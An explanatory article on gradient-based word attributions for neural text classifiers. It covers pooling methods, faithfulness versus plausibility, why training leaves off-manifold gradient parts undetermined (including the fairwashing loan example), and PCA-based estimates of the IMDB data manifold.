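# On-manifold gradient explanations for neural text classifiers

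## How a gradient becomes a score for each word

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", to a piece of text. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label from a very large set of learned numbers that don't show people why it was chosen. Explanation methods try to show why afterwards, usually by highlighting the words that mattered most. Gradient explanations need less computation than most of these methods. They score a word by how strongly the classifier's output would change if the numbers that represent that word changed slightly. On-manifold gradient explanations correct this score by counting only changes that keep the input close to the inputs that real text produces.

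*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (Melamed and Caruana, 2023) discusses an IMDB review of a Steven Seagal film. The reviewer complains of "a poor story line, an impossible plot" and gives the film one point out of ten. The classifier correctly labels the review negative, but the label doesn't show which words led to it. A person would point to "poor" and "impossible". The classifier may have relied on those words, on the rating at the end, or on some punctuation habit that happens to be common in angry reviews.

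### From words to numbers

A neural network takes in numbers, so the first step replaces each word with a word vector (or embedding), a list of p numbers. A lookup table stores one vector for each word in the vocabulary. In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) trained a network on IMDB reviews with a vocabulary of 29,493 words and 10 numbers per word. Training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the network, and no single number has to mean anything on its own.

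A text of n words thus becomes a table with n rows and p columns. For the IMDB reviews, Melamed and Caruana fix n at 500, cutting longer reviews and padding shorter ones, and set p to 64. Each review is then a table of 500 × 64 = 32,000 numbers. Read as one long list, it is a single point in a space of 32,000 dimensions. (Many models split rare words into smaller pieces, or tokens, and give each piece its own row. The arithmetic below is the same for tokens.)

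Write x for the table, xⱼ for its j-th row and f(x) for the classifier's score for one label, say "negative". The score may be a probability, or it may be the logit, the raw number that the network turns into a probability in its last step. Each of the 32,000 numbers in x has a partial derivative, the rate at which f changes when that number rises a little and all the others stay put. Together these derivatives form the input gradient, a table of the same shape as x. Its j-th row belongs to the j-th word:

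gⱼ = (∂f/∂xⱼ₁, ∂f/∂xⱼ₂, …, ∂f/∂xⱼₚ)

Standard software computes the whole table in one backward pass through the network, using the same machinery that trains it.

According to *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), researchers first developed the technique for image classifiers, where the gradient shows which pixels drive a decision. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied it to word vectors in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. They approximated the network near a given text by a linear function, f(e) ≈ w·e + b, where e holds the word vectors and w is the gradient. They took the absolute value of each entry of w as the sensitivity of the decision to the corresponding entry of e. For the sentence "I hate the movie", "hate" had high values in all three networks they trained. Each word vector had 60 entries, so the method produced 60 values per word, but highlighting a word requires a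 single score.

### One score per word

Since the separate dimensions of a word vector have no readable meaning, *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) pools the p derivatives into a single number. There are several ways to do that, and Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compare four that earlier work had used:

- L1 norm: |gⱼ₁| + |gⱼ₂| + … + |gⱼₚ|
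- L2 norm: √(gⱼ₁² + gⱼ₂² + … + gⱼₚ²), the ordinary length of the vector
- mean: (gⱼ₁ + gⱼ₂ + … + gⱼₚ) / p
- gradient times input: gⱼ·xⱼ = gⱼ₁xⱼ₁ + gⱼ₂xⱼ₂ + … + gⱼₚxⱼₚ

"Gradient norm" without further detail usually means the L2 norm. The choice matters more than one might expect. Take an invented classifier with p = 2 and three words from the Seagal review, with f as the score for "negative":

| Word | Word vector | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Mean | Gradient times input |
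|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poor | (2, 1) | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| story | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, −0.6) | 1.2 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| gets | (−1, 2) | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

Both norms rank "story" first, the mean ranks "gets" first, and gradient times input ranks "poor" first. "Story" scores zero under the mean because its two derivatives cancel. It also scores zero under gradient times input because the derivatives still cancel after each is multiplied by 0.5.

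Real classifiers produce such disagreements too. Bastings and colleagues give the example of a film-review sentence scored with a classifier built on BERT, a widely used pretrained language model. The token "eastwood" scores highest in the sentence under the L2 norm and lowest under gradient times input.

The product estimates how much the score would fall if the word's vector were shrunk to zero. For "poor", the "negative" score would fall by 0.7 if the linear approximation held all the way to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare this to the way people inspect linear models, by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. Denil and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They represent a word by a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that word's place and 0 everywhere else, so that multiplying the list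 by the lookup table gives the word's vector. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to that 1 is gⱼ·xⱼ. The product therefore measures sensitivity to the presence of the word, whereas the norm measures sensitivity to movement of its vector. Researchers studying the inner workings of language models still use the formula, which *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes is called attribution patching in that field.

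People often use norms for text because, according to Melamed and Caruana, nobody can follow the gradient from one word to another. In an image, a small step along the gradient makes some pixels slightly brighter and others slightly darker, and the result is still an image that a person can look at. But a vocabulary is a finite set of points in p-dimensional space. A small step from the vector for "poor" generally ends at a point that belongs to no word, so the direction of the step is hard to describe in words, and people usually keep only its length.

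The gradient's L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the output can rise as the word vector moves in any direction in p-dimensional space. It leaves out the gradient's sign and direction. If the gradient for "poor" were (−0.3, −0.1) instead of (0.3, 0.1), its L2 norm would still be 0.32, while gradient times input would change from 0.7 to −0.7. Similarly, a gradient that points from "poor" towards "excellent" gets the same L2 score as an equally long one that doesn't point towards any word.

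### Integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP

Three other methods appear in nearly every comparison. Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, handles cases where the output has levelled off at the input, so the gradient there is close to zero even though the input had a large effect on the output. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline (for text, usually a table of zeros) to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. The scores add up to the difference in output between the two. Computing them usually takes 20 to 300 steps along the line.

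*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which scores words without gradients. LIME deletes random sets of words from the text, records the classifier's output for each shortened version, and fits a small linear model that predicts the output from which words remain. Each word's score is its coefficient in that model.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP adds the words one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected output, and averages that change over all possible orders. The exact average takes a lot of computation, so in practice software estimates it.

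*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library for language models with six gradient methods: saliency (the plain gradient), integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, SquareGrad, VarGrad and GradientSHAP. The last four combine gradients from several altered copies of the input. The library's defaults matter when comparing results. It takes gradients of the logits, reports scores per word instead of per token, and multiplies the gradient by the input, so a user who asks for "saliency" gets a form of gradient times input unless they switch the multiplication off. Among the alternatives that Poché and colleagues list, Captum, Ferret and SHAP's own library handle classifiers, while Inseq covers only text generation.

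### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against choosing among these many conflicting methods by how good their highlights look. They distinguish two properties that many papers treat as one. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies, so they would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input.

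An explanation can have either property without the other. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. For one post, LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have nothing to do with either subject, but the highlights were useful evidence about the classifier, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the opposite case, a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but the highlights would not show which words the classifier had used.

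*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures plausibility and faithfulness separately. For plausibility, it compares the scores with the words that human annotators marked. For faithfulness, it masks the highest-scoring tokens, a tenth of the text at a time, and measures how quickly the classifier's performance falls. A recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), makes the same distinction. In the Seagal review, a highlight on "poor" is plausible regardless of how the classifier used the word.

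### A sheet of paper in a room

The on-manifold correction relies on some geometry. A sheet of paper lying flat on the floor is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. In this analogy, each point in the room represents a table of numbers. Every real text corresponds to a point on the sheet, and no text would ever produce the points elsewhere in the room. A flat sheet like this, extended without end and passing through the origin, is a subspace.

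An arrow that starts on the sheet and points up at a slant splits into two parts, one lying in the sheet and one at right angles to it. Projection keeps the first part and discards the second. If the arrow is (3, 4, 12) and the third number is height, its projection is (3, 4, 0), with length 5, and the discarded part is (0, 0, 12), with length 12. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the arrow, 25 + 144 = 169, so the arrow has length 13. In general, if b₁, …, bₘ are arrows of length 1 that span the subspace and are at right angles to one another, the projection of v onto the subspace is (v·b₁)b₁ + … + (v·bₘ)bₘ.

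Two arrows in any number of dimensions are at right angles when their dot product is zero. A flat sheet of paper in a room has only one independent direction at right angles to it, but a flat region of 2,000 dimensions in a 32,000-dimensional space has 30,000, and a gradient can have a component along every one of them.

The data manifold is the lower-dimensional region on or near which real inputs are assumed to lie. It is probably curved, like a curled sheet of paper. The tangent space at a point on the manifold is the set of directions in which an input can move a little and stay very nearly on the manifold. On the curled sheet, these are the directions within a stiff card that touches the paper at that point and lines up with the surface there. The card's tilt changes from point to point because the sheet is curled. The theory that Melamed and Caruana use assumes a flat manifold, where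 the tangent directions are the same everywhere.

Projecting a gradient onto the tangent space gives its on-manifold part. The rest is the off-manifold part, which Melamed and Caruana say is mostly left over from the network's random starting weights. The gradient norm combines both parts, and none of the six gradient methods in Interpreto separates them.

Comparing the directions of two gradients takes one more quantity, cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

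cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed, whatever their lengths. In many dimensions, unrelated arrows are nearly always close to a right angle. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.125 for word vectors with 64 numbers and less than 0.006 in 32,000 dimensions. A cosine of 0.5 is therefore unremarkable in three dimensions but very unlikely to occur by chance between two 64-dimensional gradients. Projecting the arrows onto the sheet before comparing them can also change the result. The arrows (3, 4, 12) and (3, 4, −12) have a cosine of about −0.70, but both project to (3, 4, 0), so their cosine after projection is 1.

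## Why training leaves part of the gradient undetermined

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until its outputs fit the labels of the training texts. Two classifiers with the same output for every real text fit the labels equally well. Their gradients can still differ a lot, because a gradient also depends on the outputs at nearby points that no text produces.

### A biased loan classifier

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) shows that training leaves part of the gradient undetermined in logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Logistic regression multiplies each number in the input x by a weight, adds the results and a constant c, and turns the sum, w·x + c, into a probability. The gradient of this sum with respect to x is the list of weights w, whatever the input.

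Suppose the data lie on a flat sheet, and let v be a vector at right angles to it. Then v·x has the same value, b, for every real input x. Adding λ(v·x − b) to the sum therefore changes no prediction on real inputs, because the added term is zero. But it changes the gradient from w to w + λv, where λ can be any number. If many directions are at right angles to the data, a term like this can be added for each, with its own λ, so whoever builds the classifier can choose the entire off-manifold part of the gradient.

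Anders and colleagues imagine a bank that decides on loans from gender (1 for a man, −1 for a woman) and income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient (0.9, 0.1) shows that the classifier discriminates heavily against women. The bank then adds a third feature, the tax each applicant has paid, which is always 0.4 of income. For every applicant, 0.4 × income − tax = 0, so v = (0, 0.4, −1) is at right angles to the data. The bank can therefore add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score without changing any decision, but the weights become (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), which makes gender look negligible.

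The added term doesn't change the decisions. Applicants with an income of 0.5, on a scale where the highest income is 1, pay 0.2 in tax, so the term is 1,000 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0. With c = 0, both classifiers give a man with this income a probability of 0.72 and a woman 0.30. The table adds another classifier that uses tax in place of income and has the same outputs.

| Classifier | Gender | Income | Tax | Gender's share of the L1 norm |
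|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| Tax in place of income | 0.9 | 0 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Manipulated | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 | 0.06% |
| On-manifold part of all three | 0.9 | 0.086 | 0.034 | 88% |

The second row can arise even if nobody is hiding anything. Income and tax carry the same information about these applicants, so the data don't determine how a classifier should divide its weight between them. The last row shows what remains of each gradient after projection, which is the same for all three classifiers.

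### The number 42 as an explanation

Real data manifolds are probably curved, and neural networks aren't linear, so Anders and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the data lie on a smooth manifold of dimension d in an input space of dimension D, and that the classifier's derivatives are bounded. Then for any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier with exactly the same outputs on the manifold, whose gradient there matches the target with a mean squared error of at most d/D. They prove the same for gradient times input.

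The proof builds the new classifier in small patches. Near any point of the manifold, one can choose coordinates so that the first d run along the manifold and the other D − d are zero on it. In each patch, the new classifier is the old classifier's output along the manifold plus, for each of the other coordinates, that coordinate multiplied by the slope one wants in its direction. These added terms are zero on the manifold, so the output there stays the same, but the slopes in directions off the manifold are now the chosen ones. The proof then joins the patches by averaging them with smooth weights that add up to 1 everywhere. Since the patches all have the same output on the manifold, their average has it too, and the slopes of the weights cancel because the weights have a constant sum.

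When both explanations are scaled so that every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5, each of the d entries along the manifold can be wrong by at most 1. The other D − d entries match the target exactly, so the mean squared error over all D entries is at most d/D.

The strength of this guarantee depends on the ratio of dimensions along the data to total dimensions. For images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, Anders and colleagues estimate about 30 dimensions along the data, which gives a bound of 0.04. For the IMDB reviews, Melamed and Caruana estimate about 6,000 out of 32,000, which gives 0.19. That guarantee is weak, because even a blank explanation is within 0.25 of every target on this scale. The builder can still choose the slopes in 26,000 directions, but the slopes in the other 6,000 could keep the explanation from resembling the target.

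The theorem also doesn't show whether a real network can learn such a function. Anders and colleagues tested this on three image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10). They took an ordinary trained network and trained it further to keep its old outputs while producing an explanation in the shape of the number 42. The manipulation worked on test images as well as training images. The similarity between the explanations and the target was about 0.8 (1 means identical). A single manipulated network produced the 42 under the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

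Anders and colleagues report that accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. That fits MNIST and FashionMNIST, where the largest drop was 0.24 percentage points, but on CIFAR10 accuracy fell by 0.39 to 0.94 points. So the manipulated networks match the originals closely but not exactly. Anders and colleagues tested only images and left text to future work.

### Weights that training never changes

All this requires someone who wants to mislead, but most people who look at a gradient explanation worry about whether an honestly trained classifier's gradient also has a large off-manifold part.

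Linear regression gives the simplest reason to expect training to leave part of the gradient undetermined. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) considers data whose second coordinate is always zero. The model predicts w₁ times the first coordinate plus w₂ times the second. The second product is zero for every training example, so the training error doesn't depend on w₂. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so it leaves w₂ at its random starting value. That value is the second component of the trained model's gradient with respect to its input.

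Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove how large this leftover is in a small neural network. Their inputs have d dimensions (they use d for the whole input space) and lie in a flat subspace of dimension d − ℓ, so ℓ directions are at right angles to the data. The network has m hidden neurons. Neuron i multiplies the input by its weight vector wᵢ and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

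N(x) = u₁·max(w₁·x, 0) + … + uₘ·max(wₘ·x, 0)

Each entry of wᵢ starts as a random number with mean 0 and variance 1/d, which is a standard choice. Each uᵢ is randomly either 1/√m or −1/√m and does not change during training.

A training example x changes wᵢ only if neuron i is active on it (wᵢ·x ≥ 0), and the change is a multiple of x. All the training inputs lie in the subspace, so every change to wᵢ does too. The part of wᵢ orthogonal to the subspace, ŵᵢ, therefore keeps its starting value however long training lasts.

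The gradient of the output with respect to the input x₀ is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the neurons that are active on x₀. Its off-manifold part is the same sum with ŵᵢ in place of wᵢ. Whether a neuron is active doesn't depend on ŵᵢ, because ŵᵢ·x₀ = 0 for any input in the subspace. The off-manifold part is therefore a sum of independent random vectors, one for each active neuron.

If k neurons are active, each of the ℓ off-manifold coordinates of this sum has variance k/(md), and the squared length is kℓ/(md) on average. Random vectors with many coordinates nearly all have about the average length. Melamed and colleagues use this to show that the squared length is at least half the average with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), and that it is at most twice the average with the same probability:

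√(kℓ/(2md)) ≤ length of the off-manifold part ≤ √(2kℓ/(md))

The lower bound is their Theorem 4.1. Neither bound includes the training labels or the number of training examples, so more data from the same subspace would not help.

For the IMDB reviews, d = 32,000 and ℓ is about 26,000. If half the neurons are active, the bounds are about 0.45 and 0.90. Melamed and Caruana compare the off-manifold part of the gradient with the slope expected along the data. They assume that two inputs are typically a distance of order √d apart. The output changes by a limited amount between them, so its average slope along the line joining them is of order 1/√d, or about 0.006. On these figures, the off-manifold part is about 80 to 160 times as steep.

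This ratio probably overstates the problem, because 0.006 is the slope in one direction, while the on-manifold part of the gradient combines the slopes in 6,000 directions. Before training, the random weights give the on-manifold part a length of about 0.31, by the same calculation with 6,000 in place of ℓ. The off-manifold part is then about 0.64 long and accounts for 81% of the gradient's squared length. Training can lengthen or shorten the on-manifold part, but the theorem doesn't cover that change.

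Two easy changes shrink the off-manifold part of the gradient. The first is to start from smaller weights, since this part shrinks in proportion to them. Melamed and colleagues show that an initial standard deviation of 1/(d√2), instead of the usual 1/√d, reduces it to 1/√d or less. The second is to add L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and so multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 at each training step. Nothing else in training changes the off-manifold weight components ŵᵢ, so they decay steadily towards zero.

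The decay can be slow. Anders and colleagues trained their original CIFAR10 network with a step size of 0.05 and a penalty of 0.0005. In plain gradient descent, these values multiply each ŵᵢ by 0.999975 per step, which leaves 78% of it after 10,000 steps. Reducing the upper bound from 0.90 to 0.006 would take about 200,000 steps. A stronger penalty shrinks ŵᵢ faster, but He and colleagues found in a small regression experiment that it raised both training and test error.

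### Deeper networks, curved data and learned word vectors

The theorem covers a two-layer network in which only the first layer learns, with fixed inputs that lie exactly in a flat subspace. A text classifier that learns its word vectors meets none of these conditions exactly.

He and colleagues proved that when the data lie in a linear subspace, training doesn't change the components of the first-layer weights perpendicular to that subspace. This holds for ReLU networks of any depth, even when all layers are trained. However, the later layers do change, and they can amplify or dampen the signal from these frozen components. He and colleagues show that in deep networks without ReLU, the off-manifold part of the gradient can end up smaller or larger than it started, depending on the starting weights. For deep ReLU networks, they prove only an upper bound on how much the output can change off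 the subspace, and they call this bound "by no means sharp". None of these results guarantees that the off-manifold part of a deep network's gradient is large.

Melamed and colleagues also experimented with deeper networks. They trained three-layer networks on artificial data and on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, then measured how far they had to move an input before its label changed. When the first layer started with smaller weights, they had to move the input further in directions off the subspace, while the distance along the subspace hardly changed. We would expect this if frozen weights were the cause.

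Real data also never lie exactly in a flat subspace. A small spread around it lets the otherwise frozen weights change during training, but slowly. He et al. show that, for deep linear networks, the training time needed in those directions grows as 1/σ², where σ is the size of the spread. Dividing the spread by 10 therefore makes training there take 100 times as long, and most people stop training long before that.

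Melamed and colleagues leave curved data as an open problem. *Linear Regression on Manifold Structured Data* (Liu, He and Tsai, 2023) solves a much simpler version, in which a linear function is fitted to data from a small piece of a curved manifold. The curvature determines the off-manifold slope, though not always at a sensible value. In the paper's example, the data lie on the curve y = κx², where κ measures the curvature, and the linear function is fitted to a target function that bends along x. A linear function can't bend, but y is proportional to x² on the curve, so the weight on y makes up the difference. The gentler the curve, the larger that weight has to be. With κ = 0.1, the fitted slope in the y direction is 24, while the target's true slope is 4.

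They found the same effect in 784 dimensions. They took images of the digit 2, which span only about 534 dimensions, and bent them slightly into the remaining 250. As they reduced the bending by a factor of 10,000, the length of the fitted weight vector rose from 92 to about 768,000, while the error on the data stayed the same. These weights come from solving the regression exactly, and a network trained by gradient descent might never reach such extreme values. Still, the result suggests that curvature doesn't make off-manifold slopes trustworthy, since the slopes may reflect the shape of the data more than the labels.

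The theory is harder to apply to learned word vectors, because training moves them along the classifier's input gradient, including its off-manifold part. A text's representation can therefore drift into directions that were at right angles to the data at the start, and the weights in those directions then change too. Network layout can also be a problem, because many text networks apply the same first-layer weights to every word. Those weights multiply single word vectors of, say, 64 numbers, and the vectors of thousands of different words will normally span all 64 dimensions. Then no first-layer weight is frozen, and the proof gives no lower bound.

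For realistic classifiers, the share of the gradient that lies on the manifold has to be measured. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured it for image networks in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*. To know the manifold exactly, they generated digit images from a model with 10 adjustable numbers, which gave a 10-dimensional manifold in a 1,024-dimensional space. They divided the length of the gradient's on-manifold part by the length of the whole gradient. The ratio was 0.31 for an ordinary trained network, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. Since the squared lengths of the on-manifold and off-manifold parts add up to the squared length of the whole, about 90% of the trained network's squared gradient length was off the manifold.

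This supports the main prediction of Melamed and colleagues, but leftover starting weights alone don't explain how the ratio changed during training. It started at the random level, rose quickly, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. The fall means that either the off-manifold part of the gradient was growing or the on-manifold part was shrinking, and leftover weights would cause neither. Bordt and colleagues also prove that a classifier can have perfect test accuracy and still have a gradient entirely off the manifold for nearly half of all inputs, so good accuracy is not evidence that the gradient lies on the manifold. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from inputs altered to fool it, raised the ratio to 0.68.

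### Does removing the off-manifold part correct the explanation?

The off-manifold part of the gradient accurately measures how the classifier reacts to off-manifold changes in its input, so it is not an error.

The loan classifier shows why the undetermined part of the gradient can matter. Suppose the tax rate rises from 0.4 to 0.41. An applicant with an income of 0.5 now pays 0.205 in tax, so the term that used to be zero becomes 1,000 × (0.2 − 0.205) = −5. A man's probability of approval falls from 0.72 to 0.02, and the bank stops lending to almost everyone. The weights of 400.1 on income and −1,000 on tax were a warning of this failure. Projection would have removed that warning, but it would also have revealed the discrimination that the large weights hid.

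Attackers exploit off-manifold directions too. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes the classifier give the wrong label. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, split such changes to natural images into their on-manifold and off-manifold parts. The on-manifold part contributed very little to the change of label. In the two-layer setting, Melamed and colleagues prove that a small step along one line at right angles to the data can flip the label of any input that activates enough neurons. (With ℓ = 26,000 their proof covers networks of at most about 46 hidden neurons, a restriction they put down to their method of proof.)

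For text, the threat is less direct because an attacker has to use real words and can't take a small step in an arbitrary direction. But misspellings, pasted code or strange word combinations may still land far from anything in the training data. Melamed and Caruana, who also explain a malicious-script detector, accept that a correct explanation doesn't mean the detector is safe from adversarial examples.

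The argument for removing the off-manifold part of the gradient is that it doesn't help answer the question people usually ask. Someone who asks why the Seagal review was classified as negative wants to know how it differs from reviews classified as positive. All of those reviews lie on the manifold, and the off-manifold part has no effect on any of them. In the two-layer network, that part would also be completely different if the engineers had started from different random weights, even if every review got the same label. It would be odd for an explanation of the label to depend on the starting weights.

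*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) gives some evidence that the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient matter for different things. In its experiments, ordinary adversarial examples tended to leave the manifold almost at right angles. A network's performance on new data was unrelated to its resistance to these attacks, but strongly related to its resistance to attacks confined to the manifold. The paper studied attacks and not explanations, but its results are what one would expect if on-manifold slopes govern performance on real inputs.

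Bordt and colleagues go further and hold that off-manifold components are not explanations, "even if they were highly salient to the model". In a user study, participants saw images of the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of an explanation and were asked which was more structured. They chose the on-manifold part 580 times out of 600 and never chose the off-manifold part. This shows that the on-manifold part is easier to read, which bears on plausibility, but it can't show that the rest is irrelevant to what the classifier does. The stronger claim is therefore a decision about what to call an explanation.

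Removing the off-manifold part of the gradient is a correction only for someone who wants to know what decides among real texts. That part still belongs in an account of what the function is sensitive to, so a security team that projected its gradients would lose the part it most needs.

Even for the second question, projection can give weight to a feature the classifier ignores. The original loan classifier gave tax a weight of exactly zero, but its projected gradient gives tax 0.034, because income and tax always move together in the data. Similarly, if "Steven" and "Seagal" always appeared together, projection could highlight both even if the classifier used only one. Projection can also make a bad explanation look good. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, although it has nothing to do with the classifier. They therefore treat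 alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

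## Estimating where text data lie

To separate the on-manifold part of a gradient from the rest, we need to know which directions run along the data. For the loan applicants, the tax rule determined these directions. Film reviews follow no such rule, so we have to estimate the directions from examples.

### One flat sheet for the whole dataset

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the simplest estimate by fitting a single flat sheet to all the data. It subtracts the average input from each input, treating inputs as points. It then finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The user keeps the first m directions and treats them as the tangent space at every point. On the loan data, PCA would find two directions with some variance and a third, along (0, 0.4, −1), with none.

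Real data rarely have directions with no variance, so the user has to choose m. Users usually keep enough directions to cover a set share of the total variance, and m depends heavily on that share. When Melamed and colleagues applied PCA to CIFAR10, whose images have 3,072 numbers each, 98 directions covered 90% of the variance and 216 covered 95%. PCA may also discard directions that are relevant to the label, because it selects them only by variance. For example, a rare word may determine the label whenever it appears but add very little variance.

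PCA suits data that lie close to a flat sheet, but it keeps too many directions when the data are curved. For example, points on a circle vary in two directions, so PCA keeps both, although only one direction runs along the circle at any given point. Melamed and Caruana acknowledge that PCA can count off-manifold directions as on-manifold in this way.

PCA needs moderate computing resources. For inputs of 32,000 numbers, the table of covariances has about a billion entries and takes up about 4 gigabytes, but PCA has to run only once per classifier. Each new text classifier needs its own run because it usually learns its own word vectors, which put the same reviews in different places. Image classifiers don't have this problem, since pixels mean the same thing to all of them.

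### A separate plane at each point

Anders and colleagues used two methods that let the tangent space vary from point to point. The simpler one finds the input's k nearest neighbours in the training set, fits the d-dimensional plane closest to the input and those neighbours, and uses the directions within that plane as the tangent space. The user chooses k and d, and k must be at least d because an input and its k neighbours span at most k dimensions. If k is too small, the plane fits chance variation in the sample, and if it is too large, the neighbours cover a region too curved for a plane to fit well.

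For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues used 200 neighbours and 30 dimensions, choosing 30 by checking how accurately the plane reproduced the images. Melamed and colleagues needed 153 PCA directions to cover 95% of the variance in MNIST. The two numbers are based on different criteria, but if the data are curved, we would expect a plane fitted to neighbours to need fewer dimensions than PCA on the whole dataset.

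The method works only if the neighbours are slight variations on the input. In CIFAR10, the nearest photographs by pixel distance showed entirely different things, so Anders and colleagues gave up on the method for that dataset.

Text in the form of a table probably has the same problem. The distance between two reviews is measured by comparing their words position by position. Adding "Well" to the start of the Seagal review shifts all the original words by one position, which changes nearly every row of the table but hardly changes the text. Two short reviews match exactly wherever both have padding, so they can be neighbours whatever they are about.

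For CIFAR10, Anders and colleagues used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder reconstructs the input from the code. A small change to the code should produce a slightly different but still realistic output, so the derivative of the decoder's output with respect to the code indicates directions along the manifold. This derivative is a table with a column for each number in the code. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, sorts the directions in the table by how strongly the output moves along them, and the user keeps the first d.

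Anders and colleagues prove that this gives the exact tangent space if the autoencoder reproduces every input perfectly and the decoder outputs only points on the manifold. Their proof does not cover real autoencoders, which meet these conditions only approximately. The user also has more to choose: the design of both networks, the code length, the training time, and d. Anders and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of the ten CIFAR10 classes. That may be a drawback for explanations, since an autoencoder trained only on horses is not trained to represent the directions that lead from horses to deer.

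The CIFAR10 estimate took about 48 hours on four GPUs, partly because ordinary backpropagation computes the decoder's derivative one output number at a time, and each image has 3,072 of them. Anders and colleagues note that forward-mode differentiation, which works one code number at a time, would be faster. With backpropagation, an IMDB review would need about ten times as many passes as a CIFAR10 image.

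With text, it is also hard to build a decoder that has a useful derivative and outputs actual words. A decoder that ends by picking words has no useful derivative, because a small change to its code usually changes no words and occasionally swaps one abruptly. A decoder that outputs continuous word vectors has a derivative, but most of its outputs fall between the vectors of actual words.

### The 6,000 dimensions of IMDB reviews

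That leaves PCA as the easiest method to apply to text. Melamed and Caruana used it to estimate that the IMDB reviews occupy about 6,000 dimensions. Of the 32,000 directions (500 words × 64 numbers), the first 4,000 covered 95% of the variance and the first 6,000 covered nearly all of it, which leaves 26,000 off the manifold. They take this as a hint that separating on-manifold from off-manifold gradients will help.

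The set-up of the analysis gives reasons to doubt that the figure is very informative about language, but measurements could overturn those reasons.

The number of reviews limits how many directions PCA can find. Two points span a line and three span a plane, so N reviews span at most N − 1 directions. PCA on 6,001 reviews would find at most 6,000 directions even if the reviews were random strings of words. The full IMDB dataset has 50,000 reviews, which is enough to avoid this limit, but Melamed and Caruana don't report how many they used.

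Padding is a more likely explanation. Every review shorter than 500 words has the same padding vector in its unused positions, so a position has no variance if it holds padding in every review, and very little if only a few long reviews reach it. The PCA result is what one would get if about 94 positions (6,000 / 64) varied freely in all 64 dimensions and the other 406 hardly varied. If every review had exactly 94 words and any word could appear anywhere, PCA would find 94 × 64 = 6,016 directions with some variance and 25,984 with none. All 25,984 would be in the padding, so the words themselves would have no off-manifold directions.

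Melamed and Caruana concede part of this. They ignore the padding when they explain a review, and they expect fewer off-manifold dimensions for the text alone, but they don't estimate how many fewer.

The number of off-manifold directions at a single position may well be zero. A position that can hold any word in the vocabulary can hold 64 words with linearly independent vectors, which span all 64 dimensions. A vocabulary of thousands of words would fail to span them only if training had placed all of its vectors in a lower-dimensional subspace.

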